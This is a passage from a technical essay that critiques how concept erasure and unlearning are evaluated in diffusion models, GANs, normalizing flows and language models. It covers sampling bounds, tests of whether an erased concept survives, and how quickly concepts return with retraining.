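Twenty images from one prompt tend to succeed or fail together. How much this weakens the evidence depends on which average the experimenter wants to estimate.

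The 0.075% bound still holds for the average failure rate over exactly those 200 prompts, as long as the seeds for different prompts are independent. Spreading the same total risk unevenly over the prompts only makes a clean record less likely. But the rate for any one prompt could be much higher, since twenty clean images from a single prompt are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

Users will type prompts that were not tested. In the extreme case where every prompt either always fails or never does, the 19 extra images per prompt add nothing, and a test with no failures amounts to 200 draws. The bound then rises to 1.5%, or 15,000 images in a million.

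Real models lie somewhere between independence and this extreme. Statisticians describe the position with the intraclass correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if all prompts are equally risky and 1 if each prompt always gives the same outcome. With $n$ images in groups of $m$, the effective number of independent draws is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

For a yes-or-no outcome, $\rho$ equals the failure rate of prompts that have failed once minus the failure rate of prompts that have passed once. For ESD, the figures above give about 0.48 − 0.07 = 0.41, assuming that the benchmark's fixed seed behaves like any other. At that value, the 4,000 images estimate the 12.75% failure rate only about as precisely as 450 independent images would, so the 95% margin of error grows from about 1 percentage point to about 3.

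Komaei Koma and colleagues report a standard deviation of only 10 failures around ESD's 510. They calculated this from repeated runs on a fixed set of prompts, so it doesn't measure how much the result would change with different prompts. If they used the same 20 seeds for all 200 prompts, the effective number of draws would be even smaller, because a seed that tends to produce bare skin might do so for many prompts.

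Other evaluations divide their images differently between prompts and seeds. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a single prompt, "a photo of the" followed by the object, and generates 200 images for each erased object. Because the draws are independent, zero failures would give an upper bound of 1.5% on the failure rate, but only for that wording. *SPEED* (2025) uses 80 templates for each object and ten images per template, which covers more wordings but gives less information about each. Weng and colleagues use five templates, with 30 random seeds for each.

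Standard tools do not yet measure how much the result of erasure varies from seed to seed. For example, *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) combines twelve erasure techniques and nine metrics in one software library, but none of the metrics measures this variation.

### Guarantees borrowed from language models

Researchers studying forgetting in language models worked out much of this earlier. In ordinary use, a language model picks each word at random according to its probabilities, but evaluators often make it take the most probable word every time, which gives one fixed answer per question. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, proposed sampling many answers to each question and reporting an upper bound on the chance that an answer reveals information the model was meant to forget.

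Their bound is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which extends the zero-failure formula to any number of failures. With $S$ leaks in $n$ answers and confidence $1-\alpha$, it is the $1-\alpha$ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters $S+1$ and $n-S$. They applied it to a model trained to forget Harry Potter. Judging by the fixed answers, the knowledge seemed to be gone, but for 38% of the questions the upper bound on the leak probability was above 10%.

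Scholten and colleagues draw samples for each question separately, which keeps the draws independent but, as they acknowledge, means that each bound covers only one fixed question. They suggest extending the approach to image generators, where the same formula would apply to the number of failures among seeds drawn for a fixed prompt.

*Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tries to cover a range of hostile prompts at once. It adds together the measured failure rates of the prompt stage and the image stage, plus margins for sampling error and classifier mistakes. For violence in an unaltered SDXL-Turbo, a fast image generator, the resulting bound is 73.7% with 99% confidence. The paper calls this bound loose, as expected for a model before erasure.

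A bound on the leak probability still doesn't show whether the model remembers anything. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) measured the expected score of the most revealing answer among $k$ attempts. When each answer either leaks or doesn't, this score is the chance of at least one leak. The paper applied the measure to questions about invented authors and included a control model retrained from scratch without the material to be forgotten.

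| Model | 1 attempt | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the material | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| BLUR-NPO, an existing forgetting method | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| RULE, the paper's own method | 0.001 | 0.041 |

The model that had never seen the answers reached 0.622 when given 128 attempts, presumably by guessing. A high score after many attempts is therefore weak evidence that a model remembers the answers. Similarly, if an image generator draws something like a church after many attempts, that is weak evidence that it remembers churches.

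RULE resembles Adaptive Noise Sampling. It samples answers from the current model, adds any leaking answers to the material to be forgotten, and trains again. The resulting failure rate is far below the control's, so the model has learned to avoid answers that a model without the knowledge would sometimes give by chance. A near-zero failure rate can therefore come from suppressing an answer as well as from removing the knowledge of it.

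## Tests of whether the ability survives when outputs change

A model that rarely draws churches may have lost the ability to draw them, or it may only have stopped drawing them when prompted. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* calls the second case guidance-based avoidance, in which the model steers away from the concept when the prompt asks for it but may still be able to draw it. In the first case, destruction-based removal, the model becomes unlikely to generate the concept whatever the prompt.

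### Two ways to lose a church

Bayes' rule makes the distinction more exact. For a latent $x$ and a prompt $c$,

$$\nabla_x\log p(x\mid c)=\nabla_x\log p(x)+\nabla_x\log p(c\mid x)$$

The left side is the direction the model follows when given a prompt. The first term on the right points towards latents that are likely in pictures of any kind, and the second points towards latents that fit the prompt better. Stable Diffusion estimates the first term by running the network with an empty prompt, and the second by comparing the network's output with and without the real prompt.

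Avoidance changes the second term, while destruction lowers $p(x)$ for pictures of churches. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* calls this reducing the "unconditional likelihood" in its abstract.

Both mechanisms redirect seeds, so if the old church seeds now give barns, the word "church" may have lost its effect, or churches may have become improbable. A low concept probability for the prompt "church" is just as ambiguous. An empty prompt should distinguish the two, because a model in which only the word has lost its effect should still draw a church occasionally. But even an unaltered model would presumably draw very few churches without a prompt, so counting them would be slow. The paper uses indirect tests instead.

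It applies them to seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, for ten objects and three painters' styles. Of the two ESD versions, ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u changes more of the denoising network. Gradient ascent raises the network's error on pictures of the concept. Task Vector trains the network to draw the concept more readily, then moves the weights in the opposite direction. RECE extends UCE's direct weight editing by repeatedly finding text embeddings that still produce the concept and removing them. STEREO searches for prompts that still produce the concept and fine-tunes the network against them.

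The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the concept, averaged over the 13 concepts. The last column shows how well each model still draws other things.

| Method | Concept named in prompt | Finished after 5 steps | Finished after 10 steps | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
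| ESD-u | 1.0 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

The unaltered model draws a recognisable example 78.0% of the time. All seven methods look successful and hardly differ when tested with ordinary prompts. Searches for unusual text inputs often recover the concept from UCE and ESD-x but seldom from gradient ascent and STEREO, which is broadly the same pattern as in the other tests.

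### Finishing a picture that another model began

In the completion test, the unaltered model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model runs the rest. When the unaltered model runs the first five, the model erased with UCE produces the concept 42.7% of the time.

When the unaltered model starts an image of a church and the erased model finishes it, the erased model receives an image that is already partly a church. With the noise schedule of Stable Diffusion 1.4, noise still makes up about 98% of the latent's variance after 5 steps and about 96% after 10. The remaining signal is faint, but it can fix a rough layout, perhaps a tower against a sky, which the unaltered model produced in response to the word "church". The erased model skips the steps where its own response to the word would have produced a different layout.

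The completion test is also a test of seeds, though the paper doesn't present it as one. With exact sampling, the half-finished latent traces back to one seed in the erased model, and starting from that seed produces the same finished picture. The test therefore shows that the erased model still has a church seed, without running an inversion. As with inverted seeds, random sampling might practically never draw it.

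Comparing the methods is more informative than looking at any single rate, because all seven receive the same kind of start. Gradient ascent finishes a church only 1.1% of the time, compared with 42.7% for UCE, so the start alone isn't enough to make one. General damage can't account for much of the gap. Gradient ascent draws unrelated concepts about 30% less often than UCE does, and a loss of that size would only bring UCE's 42.7% down to about 30%.

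UCE plausibly kept the knowledge, which agrees with the result from Weng and colleagues that seeds from the unaltered model still work 95% of the time in UCE's models if the prompt is empty. The evidence that gradient ascent destroyed the knowledge is weaker. Gradient ascent trains a network to do badly on noisy pictures of churches, and the completion test uses a noisy picture of a church as input. The network may therefore still represent churches in some sense but complete them badly because of that training. A control model that never learned churches would complete some percentage of them, but nobody has measured that percentage. If it were 10%, then 1.1% would be a sign of suppression, as with the language models that leaked less than a model that had never seen the answers.

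STEREO's rate rises from 3.2% to 21.2% when the unaltered model takes the first ten steps instead of the first five. Either STEREO's model retains some ability that the extra steps bring out, or ten steps complete so much of the picture that the model needs less ability to finish it. Gradient ascent's rate rises only from 1.1% to 3.2%, which is some evidence against the second explanation.

### Adding noise along the path

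The extra-noise test gives the erased model the ordinary prompt without a picture, and adds more random noise after each denoising step than any standard sampler would.

Even standard amounts of noise make the concept appear much more often. With deterministic sampling, it appears in 1.0% of pictures for ESD-u, 3.6% for ESD-x and 4.4% for UCE. With the original, noisy sampler, the rates are 13.0%, 20.4% and 16.9%. With extra noise, they reach 27.7%, 30.7% and 21.9%.

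The two kinds of sampling should agree only as far as the network's score estimates are accurate. Erasure deliberately makes those estimates wrong, and in these models the agreement seems to fail badly. After erasure, a model could have almost no seeds that produce churches with the deterministic sampler and still draw churches with a different sampler setting.

These percentages need some discounting. For the extra-noise test, the researchers ran each prompt several times, tried seven noise levels, and kept the picture that most resembled the concept's name, so 27.7% is the success rate of the best of several attempts. If they selected pictures the same way for the original sampler, the additional attempts also explain part of the jump from 1.0% to 13.0%.

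Still, the added noise contains no church, so the golf balls and churches it brings back have to come from the network or the prompt. In Zhu and colleagues' model of dogs, added noise turned a human face into a dog. Picking the best of several pictures can only select a church that the model drew. I would therefore give this test more weight than completion as evidence that ESD and UCE leave the ability in place, even though its percentages are lower.

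Low scores are less informative. Gradient ascent reaches 2.7% and STEREO 1.1%, but a model that retained the concept might score just as low if it were steered away from the concept strongly enough that the noise did not bring it back.

### Tests that supply more of the concept

In the inpainting test, the researchers cover the central part of a picture of the concept and have the erased model fill the gap. A classifier then recognises the concept in 61.7% of the pictures from gradient ascent and 69.1% of those from UCE, compared with 77.7% for the unaltered model. These results are hard to use because the classifier's input includes the uncovered parts of the picture, which presumably account for much of the recognition.

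A second measure uses CLIP to compare only the filled-in patch with the concept's name. Scores run from 22.7 for STEREO to 26.9 for UCE, with 29.5 for the unaltered model. ESD-u scores 23.9, lower than the 24.8 for gradient ascent, although the paper treats ESD-u as avoidance and gradient ascent as destruction. In one of the paper's examples, Task Vector fills in a recognisable piece of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. This may be a sign that the ability survives, but the surrounding image shows much of a painter's style, so a model could continue the swirls and colours at the edge of the gap without associating them with Van Gogh.

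The NeurIPS version of *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* adds a test that matches the two mechanisms more closely. The researchers train a small separate classifier $f$ to estimate, from a noisy latent, the probability that it shows the concept. During generation, they nudge the latent at each step in the direction that raises this probability:

$$z_t \leftarrow z_t + s\,\sigma_t\,\nabla_{z_t}\log f(z_t,t)$$

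Here $s$ sets the strength of the nudge and $\sigma_t$ scales it to the current noise level. The gradient replaces $\nabla_x\log p(c\mid x)$, the term that avoidance is supposed to have damaged. If the rest of the model is intact, this should bring the concept back, but if the model now gives churches a low probability even without a prompt, the nudge should have little effect.

The researchers report that classifier guidance revealed traces of concepts even in models that had withstood other tests. But the classifier was trained on examples of the concept, so it adds information about what a church looks like at every step. Strong enough guidance might also produce something church-like from a model that had learned only houses and barns. To know how much the classifier contributes, we'd need to use it to steer a model that never learned churches.

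The last test gives the model no extra input and tracks what it draws in place of the concept as erasure gets stronger. With gradient ascent and Task Vector, the pictures drift steadily away from the original and tend to settle on one consistent substitute. The two versions of ESD switch more abruptly and produce varied images, much like those the model draws with no prompt. The proposed explanation is that after the ability to draw the concept is destroyed, the prompt still steers the model towards the concept, so it draws the nearest thing it still can.

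This would help answer the question about seeds, because the new pictures would show which mechanism is at work. But the paper concedes that avoidance can also produce consistent substitutes. AC's stated aim is to produce a consistent substitute, so finding one isn't evidence for or against destruction.

The researchers conclude that most current methods steer away from concepts rather than remove them. The evidence for this is good for UCE and ESD, since several different tests agree and at least one of them supplies no picture. For the methods at the bottom of the table, the tests mainly show that the concept is hard to bring back. Those methods also do the most harm to unrelated concepts, which are recognisable in little more than half of their pictures.

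### Retraining an erased model

Another way to test whether the ability survives is to train the model a little more after erasure and see how quickly the concept returns. Liu and Zhang (2025) did this in *Erased or Dormant?* with two kinds of retraining, using versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which ESD or UCE had erased one of ten objects.

The first reverses ESD by training the network for about 200 steps to move its response to "church" towards the concept, where ESD had moved it away. The second uses 500 steps of DreamBooth, a standard technique for teaching a generator a new subject from example pictures. In a timing test on one object, both took less than seven minutes on a single consumer graphics card. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased object.

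| Erased model | Unaltered | After erasure | After reversed ESD | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, average of ten objects | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| ESD, church | 77.0% | 4.8% | 74.5% | 40.5% |
| UCE, average of ten objects | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |
| UCE, church | 77.0% | 25.0% | 76.0% | 78.5% |

Liu and Zhang conclude that the ability was dormant all along. The full recovery of ESD's models to 76.7% is the most impressive figure, but it may be the weakest evidence for this conclusion.

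Reversed ESD trains the network to imitate a target that includes the difference between a model's noise estimate for "church" and its estimate for an empty prompt. The paper's equation computes this difference with weights labelled $\theta$, whereas the erased model is labelled $\theta'$, but elsewhere the text refers to signals within the erased model. The erased model is an unlikely source, because ESD had trained this difference to point away from churches, so amplifying it should suppress them further. If the unaltered model supplied the target, the erased model was learning from a model that could still generate churches, and its recovery is weak evidence of what it had kept.

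DreamBooth needs pictures of the object but no teacher. Some of its results exceed those of the unaltered model. After retraining, UCE's model draws recognisable chain saws 98.5% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the unaltered model. For painters' styles erased with ESD, the average similarity score after DreamBooth is 0.67, compared with 0.22 for the unaltered model. A model can't recover more than it had, so the example pictures must have contributed something. Retraining can also lower the rate, as it did for golf balls in UCE's model, from 68.5% to 15.0%.

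### Which methods resist retraining

Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Self-Regeneration*, compared many more methods. They start with a few pictures of the erased concept, invert them with the erased model, and generate further examples by interpolating between the recovered latents. On these they train a small add-on to the network, which takes about 15 minutes. Their score is the share of the lost ability that comes back:

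$$\text{KRS}=\frac{a_{\text{retrained}}-a_{\text{erased}}}{a_{\text{unaltered}}-a_{\text{erased}}}$$

Each $a$ is the percentage of pictures in which a classifier finds the concept. The object tests used 50 prompts that the unaltered model was known to handle correctly. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Erasure method | Church | Parachute | Garbage truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 75 | 92 | 48 |
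| SPM | 75 | 65 | 21 |
| ESD | 72 | 81 | 49 |
| SalUn | 62 | 85 | 51 |
| EraseDiff | 51 | 52 | 17 |
| AdvUnlearn | 18 | 4 | 8 |
| Scissorhands | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The inversion test by Rusanovsky and colleagues barely distinguished these seven methods for churches, whereas their results after retraining range from 2% to 75%. Retraining therefore measures something about the methods that the inversion test missed.

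Polowczyk and colleagues call the two ends of the range short-term and long-term forgetting. They suggest that short-term forgetting breaks the link between the prompt and the concept but leaves the visual knowledge in place, while long-term forgetting replaces that knowledge with other content. This is close to the distinction between avoidance and destruction, but a low score can have other causes.

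One is general damage. Erasing nudity with Scissorhands raised the model's FID on everyday photographs from 17 to 129, and erasing it with EraseDiff raised it to 233. After EraseDiff, the model drew a clothed person for almost any prompt. A network in that state has to relearn how to draw pictures in general before it can relearn one concept.

AdvUnlearn resists retraining without much loss of quality (its FID for nudity was 19). But it changes the text encoder, so the network that draws the pictures should still be the original one, with its knowledge of churches intact. If so, the score of 18% for churches shows how hard it is for a small add-on to reconnect the altered text vectors to churches, and doesn't show that the model has forgotten what they look like. Resistance to retraining therefore isn't proof of forgetting, even in a model that still works well.

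### Recalling or learning for the first time

When an erased concept returns quickly with further training, the model may be learning it anew rather than recalling it. DreamBooth and similar add-ons rely on generators' ability to learn unfamiliar subjects from a handful of pictures. Ren and colleagues' Blank Canvas Diffusion learned painters' styles this way, although it had been trained on almost no art and had no prior knowledge of Van Gogh's work.

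Neither retraining study reports the natural control, which is to train a model that never learned the concept on the same pictures for the same number of steps. Without it, we can't tell how much of ESD's 72% for churches comes from knowledge that survived erasure. A version of Stable Diffusion that was never trained on churches might still learn them fairly quickly because it can already generate other buildings.

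Polowczyk and colleagues ran one check that avoids part of this problem. They took models with nudity erased, retrained them on pictures of only one sex, and tested them on the other. Features that appeared in none of the retraining pictures came back, in some cases to the level of the unaltered model. This is harder to explain as new learning, though a model that knows human anatomy from clothed figures might partly generalise from one sex to the other. An even cleaner test would be to take a model with churches erased and retrain it on unrelated pictures, since any churches it then produced would have to come from what the network already held.

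Liu and Zhang also propose a formal standard, under which a model hasn't truly lost a concept if a small change to its weights, together with some change of prompt, gives the concept a probability above zero. If the standard is taken literally, every model fails it, including one that never learned the concept, because a smooth generator always has some seeds that produce a church. A usable standard would have to say how probable the concept must become and how small the change must be, and the limit on the change would have to come from a model learning the concept for the first time.

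Even with these reservations, the retraining results show that remapping is not sufficient for every purpose. ESD's models produced the erased object in 0.5% of pictures, which would satisfy the output criterion for many purposes, but a few minutes of training with example pictures raised the rate to 47%. The amount of training needed matters to anyone who publishes a model's weights, whether that training counts as recall or as learning.

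More careful remapping wouldn't necessarily make a concept harder to restore. The picture each seed produces depends on the network's current weights, and retraining changes them. In principle, two networks could produce identical pictures for every seed and prompt, even though one never learned churches and the other is the original network with a small addition that makes it draw something else instead. No test of seeds or outputs could distinguish them, but a little further training might restore churches in the second long before the first could learn them.

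## Generators in which seeds were deliberately remapped

No one seems to have listed a concept's seeds in a text-to-image diffusion model and retrained the model to turn each one into a chosen substitute. Researchers have come closer with older kinds of generators, whose seeds are easier to work with.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a seed into a picture in a single pass. It is trained against a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. A GAN's seed usually has far fewer numbers than the picture, so most possible pictures have no seed. A normalizing flow turns a seed into a picture through a series of invertible steps, so every picture has exactly one seed. The Jacobian determinant of each step is easy to calculate, so the change-of-variables formula gives the exact likelihood of any picture.

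GANs appeared in 2014 and flows within a couple of years, according to *Image Generation Models* (2026). Diffusion models have since become dominant, so these experiments are mostly of historical interest. GANs don't estimate likelihood, as *Normalizing Flow-Based Metric for Image Generation* (2024) points out, so researchers have to generate images and examine them to check whether a GAN has forgotten a concept.

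### Redirecting seeds drawn at random

In *Data Redaction from Pre-trained GANs*, Kong and Chaudhuri (2022) continue training a finished GAN until it rarely produces pictures from an unwanted set $\Omega$. They train the discriminator to treat two kinds of picture as fake, the generator's own output and examples from $\Omega$:

$$p_{\text{fake}} = \lambda\,p_G + (1-\lambda)\,p_\Omega$$

Only training pictures outside $\Omega$ count as real. The loss is

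$$L(G,D)=\mathbb E_{\text{real}}\big[\alpha_+\log D+(1-\alpha_+)\log(1-D)\big]+\mathbb E_{\text{fake}}\big[\alpha_-\log D+(1-\alpha_-)\log(1-D)\big]$$

Training adjusts the discriminator $D$ to raise this quantity and the generator $G$ to lower it. The constants $\alpha_+$ and $\alpha_-$ are the discriminator's target scores for real and fake pictures, such as 0.9 and 0.1. Kong and Chaudhuri prove that the best generator under this loss reproduces the real pictures outside $\Omega$ and nothing else.

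The loss doesn't single out individual seeds or specify what they should produce instead. As training went on, the researchers repeatedly generated pictures from some of the seeds that had produced the unwanted class. The pictures gradually turned into other digits or objects but kept a broad resemblance to the originals.

In *Feature Unlearning for Pre-trained GANs and VAEs*, Moon, Cho and Kim (2023) specify a new picture for each seed in GANs and variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE learns to compress pictures into short codes and can decode random codes into new pictures. They sort generated pictures into those with a feature, such as glasses or bangs, and those without it. The average seed of the pictures with the feature minus the average seed of those without it gives a direction $v$. A seed's position $a(z)$ along $v$ predicts whether its picture has the feature.

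Seeds below a threshold $t$ keep their old pictures. For seeds above it, the main loss is

$$\big\lVert\, g_\theta(z) - f\big(z-(a(z)-t)\,v\big)\big\rVert_1$$

where $f$ is the original generator, $g_\theta$ is the altered one and $v$ has length 1. Each seed above the threshold should now produce the picture that the original generator would have produced if the seed had slid back to the threshold. A further term compares the structure of the two pictures. Training keeps drawing new seeds, so this is remapping by a rule that applies to all seeds, not to the entries on a list.

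The table shows how often random pictures contained the unwanted content. Each rate from Kong and Chaudhuri comes from 50,000 pictures, and the ranges cover three versions of their method. The rates from Moon and colleagues come from 10,000 pictures.

| Study | Generator | Unwanted content | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and Chaudhuri | GAN, handwritten digits | The digit 0 | 11% | 0.005–0.008% |
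| Kong and Chaudhuri | GAN, CIFAR-10 photographs | Airplanes | 13% | 0.75–1.2% |
| Kong and Chaudhuri | GAN, STL-10 photographs | Airplanes | 6.2% | 0.08–0.12% |
| Moon and colleagues | VAE, celebrity faces | Beards | 7.2% | 2.4% |
| Moon and colleagues | GAN, celebrity faces | Bangs | 6.7% | 0.42% |
| Moon and colleagues | StyleGAN, faces | Glasses | 6.2% | 0.19% |

The test seeds were not used in training, so the redirection carried over to new seeds. The figures from Moon and colleagues may make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the classifier that counted the features also sorted the images used to find $v$.

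Removing glasses changed other features too. Thirteen people compared pictures that the original and altered generators had made from the same seeds. On average, they judged that only the glasses had changed in 45% of pairs, one or two other features had also changed in 43%, and more had changed in 12%. Moon and colleagues attribute this to the training pictures, in which people with glasses tend to be older, so the direction for glasses also points towards age.

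They are also the only researchers among these to search the altered generator for seeds that produce the unlearned feature. For a GAN that had unlearned bangs, they adjusted 10,000 random seeds slightly to bring bangs back, and used a second classifier to judge the results. The share of images with bangs rose from 0.96% to 5.54%, higher than the original generator's 3.54% without a search. Some ordinary seeds therefore lie close to seeds that produce bangs. But the same search raised the original generator's rate to 14.28%, so unlearning still made bangs harder to find. The search started from random seeds, so the results don't show whether the seeds it found had already produced bangs before unlearning.

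### A retrained model that still draws airplanes

Kong and Chaudhuri distinguish redaction from deletion, which aims for the model that would have resulted from training without the unwanted pictures. In their example, the data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Deleting every data point further than 1.5 from the centre and fitting a new bell curve to the rest gives a narrower curve. With plenty of data, the new curve still has about 4% of its probability in the deleted range, compared with 13% before. A bell curve can't stop abruptly at 1.5, so a model of this kind produces values that were missing from its training data.

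They retrained a GAN on CIFAR-10 after deleting airplanes and similar pictures, and a classifier still labelled 6.2% of its output as airplanes. After redaction with a classifier's help, the figure was 1.2%. Across the ten categories, the retrained models' rates ranged from 0.14% to 10.1%. This comparison is close to the missing control experiment, and it suggests that redaction can push a concept below the level expected from a model that never learned it, as RULE did in a language model.

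There are two reasons for caution. The classifier presumably had to assign every picture to one of the ten categories, so it might have labeled a blurry bird an airplane. The paper also describes the deleted pictures as those with a cosine similarity of *at most* 0.25 to an unwanted one, which would spare the most similar pictures. The researchers probably meant cosine distance, but if not, airplanes may have remained in the retraining data.

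Moon and colleagues also compare their models with an "oracle", which they describe as trained from scratch without the feature. For the celebrity GAN, bangs appear in 0.49% of the oracle's pictures and 0.42% of the unlearned model's. But in their appendix, they describe the oracle as the original model trained further on pictures without the feature, so it isn't a control that never learned about bangs.

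### Redirecting the pictures of one person

Experiments on faces come closer to the proposal about a single picture. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Unlearning for Any Identity*, make a GAN lose one person's face using a single photograph. Their generator first converts each seed into an intermediate code $w$, then turns the code into a face. A separate network finds the code $w_u$ for the photograph. They choose a target code on the opposite side of the average face, $\bar w$:

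$$w_t=\bar w-30\,\frac{w_u-\bar w}{\lVert w_u-\bar w\rVert}$$

The total loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{local}}+\mathcal L_{\text{adj}}+\mathcal L_{\text{global}}$$

The local loss trains the generator to produce the target's face from the person's code, $w_u$. It compares the generator's internal features, the appearance of the images and their identities as measured by a face-recognition network. The adjacency loss does the same for nearby codes. Each update picks two random offsets of length up to 15 and, for each, trains the generator to turn $w_u$ plus the offset into the face that the original generator makes from the target's code, $w_t$, plus the same offset. The global loss keeps faces from more distant codes unchanged.

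The researchers measured forgetting by generating two faces from the same code, one before unlearning and one after, and scoring how similar their identities were. The score was 0.03 for the code of the source photograph and 0.17 for codes of other photographs of the same person. A simpler version of the unlearning method, which redirected one code to the average face, scored 0.12 and 0.28.

Seo and colleagues credit the adjacency loss with much of the improvement on unseen photographs, but their results are mixed. When they added the components one by one, moving the target beyond the average face lowered the score for unseen photographs from 0.28 to 0.15, and adding the adjacency loss then lowered it only to 0.14. In a separate test with the average face as the target, the adjacency loss lowered the score more, from 0.28 to 0.21. Changing the maximum offset from 10 to 30 made almost no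 difference.

These scores show that a person's old codes now produce someone else, but other codes may still produce that person, as with the model that reversed the sign of every seed. In their main tests, Seo and colleagues used codes from an inversion network built for the original generator and didn't search the altered one for new codes that produce the person.

Some of these people were never in the training data, but inversion can still recover their faces from the generator, which is the motivation for the method. Here "unlearning" means changing what a code produces, whether or not the generator learned that person's face.

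*SUGAR* (2025) later extended the task to many identities, while *LEGATO* (2026) again starts from a single source photograph and tests other photographs of the same person. *SUGAR* keeps the same-code comparison, and *LEGATO* defines its goal by what the source photograph's old code produces after unlearning, so neither definition requires other codes to stop producing the person.

### Lowering an exact likelihood

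Malnick, who later co-wrote *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, could measure forgetting more directly in *Taming Normalizing Flows* (Malnick, Avidan and Fried, 2024). That paper uses a flow trained on faces, so it controls the likelihood of the picture itself, including the stretching term that the seed tests leave out.

For a picture $x$ to forget, let $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ be the mean and standard deviation of the negative log-likelihood (NLL) over pictures to remember. The researchers calculate how far $x$ is from a target four standard deviations above that mean, and penalise the distance:

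$$d(x)=\frac{-\log p_\theta(x)-(\mu_R+4\sigma_R)}{\sigma_R},\qquad \mathcal L_F=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}S\big(\sigma_R^2\,d(x)^2\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of pictures to forget and $S$ is the logistic function, which keeps one hard-to-forget picture from dominating the average. A second loss keeps the likelihoods of remembered pictures distributed as before. Training stops when every picture to forget is close to the target likelihood, below which only about 0.003% of remembered pictures would fall.

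The researchers converted each picture's NLL into a quantile, which is the share of remembered pictures that are less likely than that picture. The table shows how far the average quantile fell.

| Photographs forgotten | Those photographs | Unseen photographs of the same person | Most similar other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | below 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
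| 15 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

Forgetting one photograph had almost no effect on other photographs of the same person. Forgetting 15 affected unseen photographs of that person about a third as much as it affected the 15 themselves. Malnick and colleagues call the effect on the unseen photographs a significant reduction.

Quantiles exaggerate how far the unseen photographs moved. If they started at a quantile of 0.38, the lowest average starting point possible for the 15 forgotten photographs, they would have ended at 0.26, which is still ordinary. In NLL, they would have moved by about a third of a standard deviation, while the forgotten ones moved by almost four. Even so, the unseen photographs were affected much more than photographs of similar people, so the model did learn something about the person during training.

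The loss has no term for nearby seeds. Running a flow backwards gives the one seed of any picture, including a forgotten one, so no one needs to search for new seeds. Like every flow, the altered flow fails the strongest version of the seed criterion, but it makes the chosen pictures much less likely.

The same method can target a feature instead of a person. Malnick and colleagues used a classifier to select all training pictures with a feature, such as an open mouth, lowered the likelihood the model assigned to them, and counted how often the feature appeared in random output. It appeared less often as training went on, and they could stop at whatever frequency they wanted.

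### Redirecting a word

In diffusion models, AC was an early method that redirected a concept to a substitute. Wen, Zeng and Ding (2026), in *AutoAnchor*, call the substitute an anchor. At each noisy latent $z_t$, methods of this kind use the difference between two noise estimates:

$$\Delta=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\,\text{target},\,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\,\text{anchor},\,t)$$

ESD uses an empty prompt in place of the anchor.

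This training doesn't compile a list of church seeds. It samples noisy latents and redirects the prompt for all of them, whether or not they would have become churches. If it worked perfectly with "building" as the anchor, each seed would give under "church" the picture it used to give under "building":

$$G_{\theta'}(z,\text{“church”})=G_\theta(z,\text{“building”})$$

The altered model's concept probability for "church" would then equal the original model's probability of drawing a church when asked for a building. This probability may be low but not zero, and the equation does not cover the village wedding.

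The anchor therefore has to differ enough from the target but still be related to it. Wen and colleagues point out that "naked" is useless as an anchor for "nude", and that an unrelated anchor such as "Mickey Mouse" gives training no useful direction. Their method has a language model write sentences containing the target, masks the word, collects the most likely replacements and filters out synonyms. It then adjusts the anchor's embedding until the original model's cross-attention maps for the anchor resemble those for the target. On average, adding these anchors to existing methods improved a CLIP score by 6.30% for removal and 6.65% for other content. CLIP scores measure resemblance, so these figures don't show how often the concept still appears.

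Wen and colleagues also give a theorem to explain why poor anchors cause damage. Realistic latents occupy a thin surface in the latent space, and without a good anchor, almost all of the training update points away from that surface. But they prove this by assuming that such updates point in roughly random directions. A random direction in 16,384 dimensions will almost certainly point away from any thin surface, so the assumption already contains much of the conclusion. The assumption is also doubtful, because the difference between a model's responses to "church" and to an empty prompt is unlikely to be random.

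### The cost to similar concepts

Removing glasses also affected people's apparent age. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) argues that some such damage is unavoidable.

They choose one layer of the network and one denoising step. For each prompt $p$, they average the layer's cross-attention output over the picture, which gives a vector $\Phi(p)$. The activation region $\mathcal R_c$ of a concept is the set of these vectors for all prompts whose pictures show it. They thicken every region slightly and measure how much of the target's region other concepts share:

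$$\kappa=\frac{\text{vol}\big(\mathcal R_{\text{target}}\cap\mathcal R_{\text{others}}\big)}{\text{vol}\big(\mathcal R_{\text{target}}\big)}$$

Suppose erasure lowers the chance of the target to at most $\varepsilon$ for *every* prompt. Let $\gamma$ bound the average distance that erasure moves $\Phi(p)$ for prompts about other concepts. The theorem states that

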